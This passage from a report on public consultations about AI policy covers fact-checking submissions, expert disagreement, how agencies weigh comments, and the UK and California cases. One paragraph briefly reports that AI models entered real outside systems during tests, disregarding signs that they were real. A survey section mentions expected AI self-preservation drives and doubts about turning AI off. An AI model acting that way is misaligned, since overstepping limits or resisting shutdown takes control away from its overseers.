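An experienced researcher needed 26 working days to check 105 pages of tobacco submissions in this way, or about four pages a day. At that speed, 200 two-page submissions would take 100 days. Most letters from individuals would take less time because they cite few sources. A language model could also help to extract claims and find the documents, if people tested its output. For a consultation with thousands of replies, checking a random sample is the only realistic option.

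### What the public knows about AI

Some mistakes about how AI works are widespread. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. In fact, a language model generates its answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training, although many chatbots can also search the web first.

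This mistake could affect what people ask governments to do. An illustrator who imagines a database might ask for a right to have her drawings deleted from it. Deleting the files from a company's training data would not by itself remove their influence from a model the company had already trained. The mistake would not affect her complaint that the company never asked her permission.

Many people also don't notice when they are using AI. iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don't Realize They're Using It* (2025) reports a Gallup-Telescope survey in which an estimated 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features in the past week, but about two thirds didn't realise it. Both figures depend on which products the researchers count as AI. Someone who uses a navigation app and says they never use AI may just define AI more narrowly.

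Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. The question tested associations rather than knowledge, and people who think of a film first may still understand chatbots well. But the results suggest that officials would be wrong to assume most people picture a film robot when they write about AI.

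None of these figures can substitute for the missing rate. People who write to governments are self-selected, and they may know more than average about the part of AI that affects them. They may also leave out anything they are unsure of. An illustrator who is wrong about how a model stores information can still write a submission that contains no false statements.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. Participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test, and the researchers removed practitioners who gave themselves less than 3 out of 5. The sample doesn't represent the general public, because the researchers recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey exchange site, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI.

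The two groups had very different opinions:

| Opinion | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not train on copyrighted work without explicit consent | 64% | 90% |
| AI is definitely incapable of creativity | 32% | 74% |
| AI's effect on society is currently negative | 46% | 83% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |

A fact-checker could not mark any of these opinions false. Consent is a question of values, and the opinion about creativity depends on how the word is defined. The last opinion is also a judgment, even though the areas included healthcare and research, where AI has clear uses. To judge "net benefit", people have to weigh those uses against the harms, and they can do so differently while agreeing on the facts. A fact-checker could mark a claim such as "Doctors have never found a use for AI" false.

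Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to become better informed about AI, which may be true, but their survey can't establish it. They cite a 2020 Australian survey in which most people understood AI reasonably well even if they thought they knew little about it, so people's own ratings may be a poor guide to how much they understand.

Governments also have some responsibility for misinformed submissions. Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, Colombia and the United States all published background material for their consultations, but that none made an effective effort to give citizens the information they needed to comment.

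### Questions on which AI experts disagree

A checker needs to know whether specialists agree on a claim about AI before marking it false. Specialists disagree about catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

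The experts were also divided on statements that members of the public might make, so a submission that takes either side is not misinformed. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

Some of the disagreement may come from gaps in the experts' own knowledge. Field found that 63% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Field thinks their unfamiliarity helps explain their lack of concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject.

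Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, so the percentages are rough. A checker only needs to know whether disagreement exists, and the percentages are good enough to show that it does.

Claims that AI has feelings belong in the same category. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Most people in both groups thus thought conscious AI was unlikely at the time, but no accepted test could settle the matter. A checker should therefore leave out both "chatbots can suffer" and "a machine can never feel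 anything".

### Misunderstandings among officials

Legislators and officials can also misunderstand AI, and they may get their misconceptions from experts. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and described the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of participants as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so industry may have made up slightly under half.

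Leach found three "misunderstandings" that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it serve the country's values. These are mostly forecasts and political positions. A checker following the procedure above would set them aside, so they cannot provide an error rate for the hearings.

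Some ideas changed as they passed from witnesses to senators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. Without Altman's qualification, the forecast sounded more like a fact. A checker could look for similar changes in submissions by comparing a claim with the testimony or press release it came from.

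Leach's paper also takes sides in open debates, for example by stating that AI models copy rather than learn. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) has a similar problem. It argues that the US Copyright Office had four major misconceptions about generative AI. One is about how the technology works, and a checker could test it. Another is the office's analogy between an AI model and an artist working on commission, which lawyers can reject without showing that anyone got a fact wrong.

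### How verdicts age

In 2023, someone who told a government that AI would act outside its instructions had little evidence to cite. By September 2026, Anthropic had documented several cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, and they disregarded signs that the systems were real. The cases support the fear that AI can overstep the limits people intend, but not the idea that it does so out of hostility.

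An official who marked the 2023 claim false would have been wrong even at the time, because the claim was a forecast, and a lack of evidence for a forecast doesn't show that it is false.

Other claims were once true but no longer are. In January 2023, it was correct to write that ChatGPT could not look anything up on the internet. Leach mentions that OpenAI began to give certain versions internet access later that year. The same claim would be false in a 2026 submission, and a campaign group that reuses an old letter could easily repeat it.

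Checkers should therefore record two verdicts on each claim, one based on the evidence available when the submission was written and one based on current evidence. The first is the fair way to judge the writer. Officials making policy need the second, especially if they are using submissions from several years ago.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Checking claims against official evidence works only if that evidence is right. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but some remained until 2012.

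The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and, in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), described what went wrong. Government scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, so that plants could not absorb it. This happens in clay soils, but the soil of the Cumbrian hills is acidic and peaty, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass.

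The farmers knew little about caesium but understood sheep well enough to foresee problems with one of the scientists' experiments. The scientists kept sheep in fenced plots to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers told them that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored this advice and later abandoned the experiment because of these problems.

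The farmers' warning was checkable and correct. Someone who checked it in 1986 against only the government's own documents might well have marked it false. Officials who check submissions on AI should therefore also use sources other than their own department's papers and developers' descriptions of their products.

The farmers were right about the behaviour of animals they worked with every day, but the case doesn't show that lay people are usually right when they disagree with scientists. A checker can judge submissions about AI in the same way, by asking what the writer has had a chance to observe. A nurse may be wrong about how a company trained its hospital alert software. But if she writes that her colleagues ignore it because it raises so many false alarms, the checker should ask staff on the ward before asking the manufacturer.

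## How agencies weigh comments, and how they should

Officials can ignore accurate advice, as government scientists did when the Cumbrian farmers advised them about sheep. Officials' treatment of comments is easiest to study in American notice-and-comment rulemaking, because agencies publish the draft rule, the comments, their answers and the final rule. The main studies show how agencies tend to read comments, but they did not look at AI rules in particular, so their percentages may not apply to consultations on AI.

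An agency shows procedural responsiveness when it mentions or answers a comment, and substantive responsiveness when it moves the final policy in the direction the commenter asked for. It can answer an objection at length without changing the rule.

### How staff sort comments

*Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2012) describes how agencies review comments in stages. A group of mostly career officials, including programme staff, scientists, lawyers and economists, first reads and summarises the comments and drafts the agency's answers. Senior lawyers and political appointees then review the draft, as does the White House if the rule is significant. The career officials need facts and arguments that will hold up in court. The appointees also watch for signs of trouble with Congress, the press or the president's staff.

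Agencies group identical letters with software and sometimes pay contractors to read very large files. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, collected examples of how agencies then deal with the letters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received about 500,000 comments on a 2005 rule about mercury from power plants. It answered 300 distinct comments in a separate document, but more than 400,000 others were not described there. The Bureau of Land Management said that most of the 18,000 comments on a grazing rule were form letters and that it had not tried to track the duplicates.

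Agencies pay closer attention to sophisticated comments. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar interviewed lawyers and agency officials and identified five signs of sophistication, which Mendelson lists. The writer is aware of the legal limits on the agency, gives a concrete example or a distinct logical argument, supplies legal or factual background, interprets the statute, and proposes an explicit change to the draft. Anyone can do these things, but organisations do them far more often than individuals.

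### Why officials say that comments are not votes

The US Forest Service received 1.2 million comments on a plan to protect roadless forests. Its analysts said they would make "no attempt to treat input as if it were a vote". Courts take the same view. In 1987 a federal appeals court wrote that the majority of commenters do not prevail "by sheer weight of numbers".

Some statutes bar agencies from considering public preferences. Officials deciding whether the polar bear is a threatened species must rely on scientific and commercial data, regardless of how many commenters say they love polar bears. Even where the law is less strict, agencies must give reasons that a court would accept. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a rough count of comments for and against may show how interested people are in a topic, but that it must base its rules on the facts and the law.

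Comments would also work poorly as votes because commenters are self-selected, some identities are fake, and some people comment repeatedly. Farina and colleagues cite the political scientist Stuart Shulman, who found that more than half of the emails about the mercury rule and the polar bear came from people who had each sent at least two form comments, and in some cases more than 300.

These are good reasons not to count comments as votes, but they do not justify ignoring what people want. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed closing most of Assateague Island's seashore to jet skis but allowing them in two areas. Of 7,600 comments, 7,264 asked for a complete ban. The final rule discussed safety, crowding and other technical matters, but not the case for a full ban. Mendelson acknowledges that a separate environmental document, which was hard for the public to obtain, may have addressed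 some of these comments.

Agencies occasionally act on preferences. In 2000 the Department of Agriculture decided that producers could not label irradiated food "organic", and gave consumer preference, as expressed in the comments, as its only reason. Three years earlier, the agency that regulates car safety had received 700 comments about switches for turning off airbags. About 600 came from members of the public, nearly all of whom wanted any owner to be able to have a switch. The agency thought people were overestimating the danger of airbags, so it held focus groups to find out whether better information would help. It then sharply restricted the switches, despite the comments, and added a public information campaign.

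The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Broadening Public Engagement in the Federal Regulatory Process* warns that efforts to attract new participants may raise false hopes, because feedback is often most useful when it addresses economic, scientific and technical questions, though it adds that personal stories still matter. To be honest with the public, an agency should say in its invitation which of these kinds of feedback it can use.

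### What studies of influence have found

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules from four US agencies, leaving out any rule with more than 200 comments. As Mendelson reports, businesses sent over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, and the agencies seemed more responsive to businesses. The Yackees checked whether this was because businesses wrote better comments, using five rough signs of quality, such as whether a comment was longer than a page or had documents attached. These signs did not explain the difference in responsiveness.

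Cuéllar (2005), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, studied thousands of comments on three rules, about financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance, and reached a different conclusion. A comment's sophistication affected whether the agency accepted its suggestions, even after Cuéllar controlled for who had sent it. Lay people nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, and interest groups did not always raise the same ones.

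Both studies find ordinary individuals at a disadvantage, and they may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose officials accept 40% of the suggestions in sophisticated comments and 10% of those in other comments, whoever sends them. If 80% of businesses' comments are sophisticated but only 10% of individuals' comments are, officials will accept 34% of businesses' suggestions (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 13% of individuals'. Businesses can therefore do better even when officials ignore who sent a comment. The Yackees' measures of comment quality may have been too crude to detect this, as they partly acknowledged, and Cuéllar's three rules are a small sample.

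One of Cuéllar's cases is the US Treasury's rule on law enforcement's access to people's financial information, written after the attacks of September 2001. More than 70% of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy, according to Cuéllar (2004), an earlier version of the article. The Treasury made administrative changes in response to comments from businesses and their representatives, but its discussion of the final rule did not mention privacy. Groups that usually defend privacy do not appear to have taken part, so nobody turned the individuals' worry into the kind of argument officials are used to answering.

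*When Will They Listen*, Shapiro's study for the Mercatus Center, covers 12 rules with an economic impact of at least $100 million each. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them. The rate varied with what commenters asked for and how they argued.

| Type of comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Asks for clearer wording | 54% |
| Asks for a change of substance | 38% |
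| Asks for a less strict rule | 41% |
| Asks for a stricter rule | 35% |
| Makes an economic argument | 29% |
| Makes a legal argument | 14% |

Agencies gave legal arguments the longest answers but agreed with them least, presumably because they write those answers with a future lawsuit in mind. They also wrote longer answers when several commenters raised the same issue, but were no more likely to agree. How often an agency discusses a subject is therefore a misleading measure of what it changed.

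Larger files consist mostly of campaign letters. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* examined all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules from the Biden administration. It describes a two-tiered system, with well-resourced organisations that comment regularly in one tier and individuals and small community groups in the other. Most of the individuals' comments were anonymous, and the great majority came from mass campaigns. These figures don't show whose comments succeeded.

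Judge-Lord (2021), in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail*, traced millions of comments made between 2005 and 2020 to the groups behind them, using software that detects copied text. Just 100 organisations had mobilised over 80% of the comments. Most were public interest groups that lobbied in the same coalitions, and fake grassroots campaigns by businesses were rare.

The most direct evidence on whether campaigns work comes from a study by Steven Balla and colleagues, which Judge-Lord discusses in a related chapter, *Policy Influence*. They examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings. The EPA referred to campaigns in its responses, but less often than to other comments. Its final rules generally did not make the changes commenters wanted, especially those requested through campaigns.

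### Why measured influence can mislead

Much of the lobbying takes place before a draft appears. Mendelson notes that agencies often talk to interested parties at that stage and hear disproportionately from the companies they regulate, because they need those companies' information and cooperation. Once the draft is out, the law discourages big changes by requiring another round of comments if the final rule departs too far from the draft. Suppose a cloud company persuades officials to exempt small data centres from an energy rule before they publish the draft. The company then files a formal comment asking them to keep the exemption, and they do. Researchers who compare the draft with the final rule will find no change and may conclude that the company had no influence.

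Researchers who count only changes to a draft also miss the campaigns that succeed in defending it. Brookings' *More than spam* covers 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, and 16% of them attracted at least one campaign. In 57% of the campaigns, people asked the EPA to adopt the rule as proposed. In 30% they asked for stricter standards, and in 14% for weaker ones or no rule at all.

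Measuring influence by whether people got what they asked for creates the opposite error. If an agency finalises nine out of ten drafts unchanged and throws away every campaign letter unread, campaigns that support the drafts will still appear to succeed 90% of the time. Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported the drafts of the Obama administration and opposed those of the first Trump administration. The same organisations could therefore appear more influential under Obama than under Trump, even if officials treated their letters the same way.

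Shapiro suggests that some agencies propose more than they want so that they can appear responsive when people object. If so, part of the 42% reflects concessions that officials had planned from the start.

Judge-Lord objects to comparing campaign letters with technical comments, because the same group often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that collects signatures, both working towards the same result. *Policy Influence* therefore treats each coalition of groups as a unit and uses a hand-coded random sample of rules to see whether each coalition got what it wanted.

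The chapter reports little evidence that campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions backed by more legislators did better. But legislators disproportionately supported business-led coalitions rather than the public interest groups that run most campaigns. These are correlations, and groups may choose when to campaign based on their perceived chances of winning, which could hide a real effect.

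Comments can also help an agency do what it already wants. In 2011 an EPA official defended a clean air rule before a hostile congressional committee by pointing to more than 800,000 supportive comments. According to Brookings, about two thirds of those comments came from campaigns. Comparing the draft rule with the final one would not detect this kind of help.

### Should preferences count?

Whatever influence comments have now, officials still need to decide how much weight people's preferences deserve. Mendelson argues that preferences should sometimes count, in five steps:

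1. Legislators leave agencies to settle questions of value as well as fact. Officials who regulate infant bath seats have to decide how much risk of drowning is tolerable for the sake of parents' convenience.
2. Technical expertise does not qualify officials to answer such questions, and nobody elected them to do so.
3. Presidents and legislators provide only some of the missing democratic control. Elections are infrequent and combine many issues, and Congress oversees agencies irregularly.
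4. Comments tell officials what people value when they consider a specific proposal, which a vote for a president cannot do.
5. Agencies tend to pass over such comments. The regulator of bath seats, for example, gave no response to people who argued that it should ban them.

Mendelson concludes that agencies should either engage with these comments, without counting them as votes, or tell the public that they will give preferences no weight. Comments about values would deserve special attention if they were numerous, expressed a strong majority view, concerned something the agency may legally consider, were coherent and persuasive, and conflicted with the agency's plan. The agency could then investigate further through a poll, focus groups or a randomly chosen jury, or refer the issue to senior officials. It would have to explain its eventual choice, but courts would check only that it had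 acknowledged the public's views.

Farina and colleagues agree that many rules involve choices between values. They dispute the fourth step, because preferences can rest on very different amounts of information and thought. They distinguish four types, illustrated here with invented comments about AI:

| Type of preference | How people form it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | A quick reaction without information about the issue | "AI gives me the creeps. Ban it." |
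| Group-framed | Information from a group they identify with | "My union has warned us that this draft will cost us our jobs." |
| Informed | Fairly full information and arguments from both sides | "I see why small firms want an exemption, but their software can do just as much harm." |
| Adaptive | An informed preference adjusted to what is workable | "I'd like a ban, but I could accept a licence with yearly checks." |

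Elections give equal weight to all four kinds of preference, because voters need not explain themselves. A rule gets its legitimacy from reasons, so Farina and colleagues argue that rulemaking needs informed or adaptive preferences. Mass comments mostly express group-framed preferences. A reasonable official would assume that the senders had incomplete information and had not considered competing arguments or solutions between total acceptance and total rejection.

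In one experiment on deliberation, most participants at first wanted to cut US foreign aid, but after learning its share of the budget, most wanted to increase it. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that information doesn't always change people's minds this way. They add that political appointees already attend to mass comments and can give them whatever weight the comments' political force deserves.

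Mendelson anticipated some of these objections. People usually put their names to form letters, so the letters probably match their views reasonably well. Campaigns also help large, scattered groups, such as everyone who drinks tap water, to offset the advantage of companies that can afford lawyers. The reply that campaigns can reach far more people than an opinion poll is weaker, because a poll of 1,000 people chosen at random is a better guide to public values than 100,000 letters from people who chose to write.

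Judge-Lord's later findings are a problem for both positions. If 100 organisations mobilise most comments, checking whether comments are numerous and express a strong majority will mainly show which side is better organised. Farina and colleagues are also probably too confident that politics will give due weight to the public's values, if legislators tend to side with business-led coalitions.

The airbag case suggests a way to combine the two positions. The letters would have failed Farina and colleagues' test because they rested on what the agency considered a misunderstanding, but they still gave the agency a good reason to hold focus groups. Officials can use comments to discover which values are at stake, then use a survey or a randomly selected panel to find out how widely people share them. Doing this for every rule would be too expensive, so it makes most sense when a decision depends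 on values and the comments raise an objection that officials had not considered.

Mendelson recommends that agencies ask about values before drafting a rule, when a good answer can still affect the overall approach. Most of the large AI consultations took place at that stage. At that point, it is also unfair to dismiss respondents for not discussing workable options, since the agency has not yet shown them any.

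### Situated knowledge

Farina and colleagues want lay people to contribute more situated knowledge, meaning what they know from living or working with the thing to be regulated. Their evidence comes from Regulation Room, an experimental website where Cornell University researchers worked with the US Department of Transportation to help the public discuss draft rules.

One draft rule would have required more truck companies to record drivers' hours electronically. Drivers described having to pull over in unsafe places because unexpected traffic had used up their legal driving time. The department expected companies to save money on paperwork, but owners of small firms replied that they had no office staff and that their drivers did the paperwork in their own time. In a discussion of long runway delays, a pilot explained that some airlines' pay systems gave crews a reason not to return to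 the gate.

Farina and colleagues admit that none of these comments was likely to change the department's thinking radically, but each gave officials a better idea of how the rule would work in practice. One such comment can be enough, because a fact about truck drivers' paperwork doesn't become more useful when 10,000 people send it. With preferences, by contrast, officials need to know how many people agree.

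Farina and colleagues would seek more participation in some rules but not all. They suggest that agencies first ask which affected people rarely comment, what those people are likely to know, and whether the agency can explain the issues well enough for them to contribute. By this test, a rule on hospital alert software would be a good candidate, because nurses see how the software behaves on a ward and few of them read the Federal Register. A technical standard for chip packaging would probably not be a good candidate.

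They make an exception for rules that depend on people's first impressions. When the Department of Transportation tested labels for fuel-efficient tyres, someone pointed out that a picture of a rain cloud looked like a cowboy hat. Labels for AI-generated content, one of the subjects of Canada's 2026 consultation, raise the same issue. An icon that ordinary viewers misread at first glance has failed, even if those viewers know little about AI policy.

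### What makes people regard rulemaking as democratic

In April 2025 the White House said that repealing a showerhead rule did not require public comment because the president had ordered the repeal. It also told agencies to skip public comment when repealing regulations it considered unlawful. Agencies still use public comment, but the dispute over skipping it raises the question of whether the public would miss it.

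Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, ran experiments with 5,805 people. In the first experiment, participants read that the US aviation regulator was considering raising airline pilots' retirement age from 65 to 75. Different participants read different accounts of how the agency would decide, then rated it from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including accountability, fairness and trustworthiness.

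| How the agency would decide | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Officials decide alone | 4.42 |
| Officials invite comments | 4.57 |
| An official "public advocate" comments for the public | 4.75 |
| A panel of ordinary people advises | 4.76 |
| Officials invite comments and seek out groups that might not reply | 4.88 |
| Companies, unions, safety advocates and passengers discuss a proposal | 4.88 |
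| The same discussion, followed by comments and written answers | 5.05 |

Inviting comments alone made little difference, with a gain of 0.15 points that was not statistically significant. Discussion followed by comments raised the rating by 0.63 points, about half a standard deviation. Trump and Harris voters gave broadly similar answers.

The comparison slightly disadvantages ordinary comment periods. Participants who read only about an invitation to comment were not told that the agency would answer, as American agencies must in a real rulemaking, so their version was closer to a request for information. The promise of written answers probably explains only a small part of the gap, though, since adding comments and answers raised the ratings by just 0.06 points for a panel of ordinary people and 0.03 for a public advocate. The agency would also adopt or publish any proposal the discussion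 group agreed on, and participants may have been responding to that power as much as to the discussion.

In a second experiment, about 1,800 people chose between pairs of procedures that also differed in speed. Delays began to count against a procedure somewhere between 18 and 25 months. But when a discussion among affected groups added 51 months, participants still preferred it to a draft that officials wrote alone in four months. They no longer did when it added 102 months.

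These results support Mendelson's view that people care about having a say, and Farina and colleagues' view that the kind of participation matters. They don't show whether officials should give weight to form letters, because no version of the story mentioned any, and a procedure that seems democratic may still produce a bad rule. The participants judged a short story about an agency rather than a decision that affected them, and two thirds were college graduates.

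### One comment from an illustrator

Suppose a government has drafted a rule that would let AI developers train on published pictures unless the artist opts out, and an illustrator sends this comment: "I illustrate children's books. Two of my five publishers now make their covers with AI, and I'm scared I'll have no commissions left by next year. It's wrong that companies can do this. Please protect artists."

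| Part of the comment | What it is | How an official can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five publishers make covers with AI | Evidence from experience | Identifies a kind of work that AI may be replacing, which staff can check |
| No commissions left by next year | Forecast | Shows what she expects, but not what will happen |
| It's wrong that companies can do this | Value judgement | Shows that she objects on principle, but "this" could mean training on her pictures or using AI for covers |
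| Please protect artists | Preference about the outcome | Shows whose interests she puts first, but proposes no measure |

In Mendelson's view, the third and fourth parts matter only if many other people write something similar and the draft conflicts with their view. The agency should then find out how widely the public shares the objection and explain its decision.

Farina and colleagues would probably value the first part most, even if nobody else mentioned book covers. They would give the appeal to protect artists little weight, because nothing in the comment shows that she has considered other interests, such as those of a small publisher who could never afford a cover artist. That seems a fair reason not to let her preference decide the rule, but it doesn't justify classifying the whole comment as "non-substantive".

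With a few more facts, the same illustrator could write a much more useful comment: "Two of my five publishers stopped ordering covers from me in March and now use AI. Covers were a third of my income. Your draft lets me opt out on my own website, but most copies of my pictures are on booksellers' sites, which I don't control. I'd rather you made developers ask permission. If you keep the opt-out, make it apply to a picture wherever it appears."

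The new version gives a date and an amount that officials can check. She also points out a practical flaw the drafters may have missed, which is situated knowledge. She still says she prefers permission, but adds a second-best solution she could accept, which makes it an adaptive preference. The comment now shows at least two of Cuéllar's signs of sophistication, a concrete example and an explicit change to the draft, without any legal language. A chatbot could improve the wording, but she would have to supply the facts about her commissions.

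Officials would still have to notice that the comment doesn't show that any developer trained on her pictures and that, as with the licences Szymczak wanted, a better opt-out might not bring the lost work back.

The illustrator shouldn't have to guess what officials need. Mendelson recommends that agencies ask focused questions, and Farina and colleagues recommend plain summaries of the draft and people to help newcomers comment. Holm and Goodwin (2025), both of the Center for Progressive Reform, also propose technical assistance. Two questions would have drawn out most of the information missing from her comment: "Have you lost paid work to AI, and if so, what work and when?" and "Would the proposed opt-out work for you?" If the consultation has already closed, an official can still write to her and ask.

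## Tracing whether submissions changed AI policy

A government's own account is rarely enough to establish whether public comments changed its AI policy. Officials can thank the public for improving a document they barely altered, or say that comments led to a decision they had already made.

### Four tests for influence

A claim that submissions changed a policy should pass four tests:

1. **Movement:** the policy differs from what officials planned before the consultation.
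2. **Direction:** respondents asked for that difference.
3. **Reasons:** officials refer to the submissions when they explain the change.
4. **Rival causes:** other pressures, such as a court case or a governor's letter, would not have produced the same change on their own.

A government shows substantive responsiveness when its policy changes in the direction submissions asked for, and procedural responsiveness when it cites them. Checking whether the policy changed requires an earlier version, which a request for information usually lacks. Whether the consultation caused the change is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without it.

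A match between a request and a policy is stronger evidence if the match was unlikely to happen anyway. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% belief that comments shaped a policy, and assumes that a policy shaped by comments would match the request 90% of the time. A general request, such as lighter regulation, might have had a 60% chance of success without any comments. By Bayes' rule, a match then raises the probability of influence only to

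(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

If the request was for an unusual phrase that had a 1% chance of appearing anyway, the same calculation gives 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is useful to look for small, unusual changes as well as large ones.

### Britain's retreat from the copyright opt-out

The British government stated a preference before it consulted, so any change in its position is easy to check. In December 2024 it set out four options for AI training on copyrighted works: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception to copyright, or create an exception from which owners could opt out. It preferred the exception with an opt-out. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, withdrew that preference and adopted no other option.

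The consultation drew 11,520 replies, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. There are two sets of percentages. The first, from an earlier progress report, the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, covers only the online replies. For the second, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who replied by email.

| Preferred option | Online replies only | Online replies and emails |
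|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

The emails must have been much less one-sided than the online replies. If both columns show shares of all the replies they cover, about 8,900 people chose licensing online and about 9,330 did so overall. That leaves about 430 of the 1,410 emails, or 31%, though rounding could move this figure by several points. Roughly as many people emailed in favour of leaving the law unchanged. Campaigners had circulated template answers to the online form, which many respondents repeated or built on, and this may explain part of the difference.

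The government moved away from the option that most respondents opposed. But several AI developers also opposed it, because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use. They wanted a broad exception instead. Since dropping the option answered objections from both sides, the government's other decisions are clearer evidence of how far it followed the majority.

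| Request | Who made it | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their training sources | Most respondents | Develop best practice with industry, with no new law for now |
| Apply British copyright law to models trained abroad | Several copyright owners | No change for now |
| Label AI-generated content | Respondents from most sectors | Explore best practice with industry |
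| End the special protection for works made wholly by AI | Most people who answered that question | Proposes to end it |

Creators did better than this table suggests, because existing law favours them. Anyone who copies protected works in Britain for commercial AI training generally needs permission, and 91% of respondents wanted to keep that law or strengthen it. However, large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. Creators keep the rights they had but gain little new help in enforcing them.

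The government also passes the test of giving reasons. It said officials had read every response individually, and it cited the strong views in the consultation as one reason for its decision, along with gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry and in other countries' laws.

Some of the respondents' arguments also appear in the official analysis. Many individuals used a template to warn that small creators would be the least likely to reserve their rights. Officials described a scenario in which many works stay available for training because opting out is difficult, especially for individuals and small firms. They compared it with the developers' scenario, in which owners opt out in large numbers, and concluded that they could not tell which would happen. Professional bodies such as the Creators' Rights Alliance had also complained about the burden on individuals, so the argument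 cannot be credited to the template alone. Still, the template contained an argument that officials used, which a count of signatures would not show.

Parliament is the most obvious rival cause. Copyright became a major issue while the Data (Use and Access) Bill was before it, and the House of Lords voted several times for stronger disclosure rules. Section 136 of the resulting Act gave the government nine months to report on its four options. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the government published its report on the last day allowed. The deadline explains the report's timing. Parliament did not dictate the conclusion, although ministers would have faced the same opponents again if they had kept the opt-out.

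Well-known artists also campaigned against the opt-out. According to a BBC headline quoted in beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the government backtracked after their outcry. A headline is weak evidence that the outcry caused the reversal. The outcry and the consultation probably strengthened each other, because campaigners used the consultation to collect support.

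The third possible explanation is weak economic evidence. The UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identifies areas where the government needs more evidence. Officials could not say whether an exception would attract much investment, because developers can choose where to train their models. They had also said they would not go ahead with the opt-out unless they were confident it would meet their aims.

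But the evidence was presumably no better in December 2024, when the government preferred the opt-out, so gaps in the evidence alone cannot explain why it changed its mind. The opposition made it harder to proceed without good evidence. Submissions were a large part of that opposition and probably contributed to the retreat, but nothing shows that they would have been enough without Parliament and the artists. The government did not adopt the option that 81% of respondents chose.

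### California's rules on automated decisions

California provides a more detailed record. Its rules bind businesses, and state law requires an agency to summarise each objection or recommendation and explain how it changed the rule in response or why it did not. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, spent more than three years on rules for "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning software that makes decisions such as who gets a job or a loan.

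The California Privacy Protection Agency published its formal proposal in November 2024 and took comments until 19 February 2025, after extending the deadline because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It narrowed the draft in May, took comments on the new version until 2 June, and adopted the rules on 24 July. State lawyers approved them in September. The agency announced the approval in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), saying its board had carefully considered hundreds of comments.

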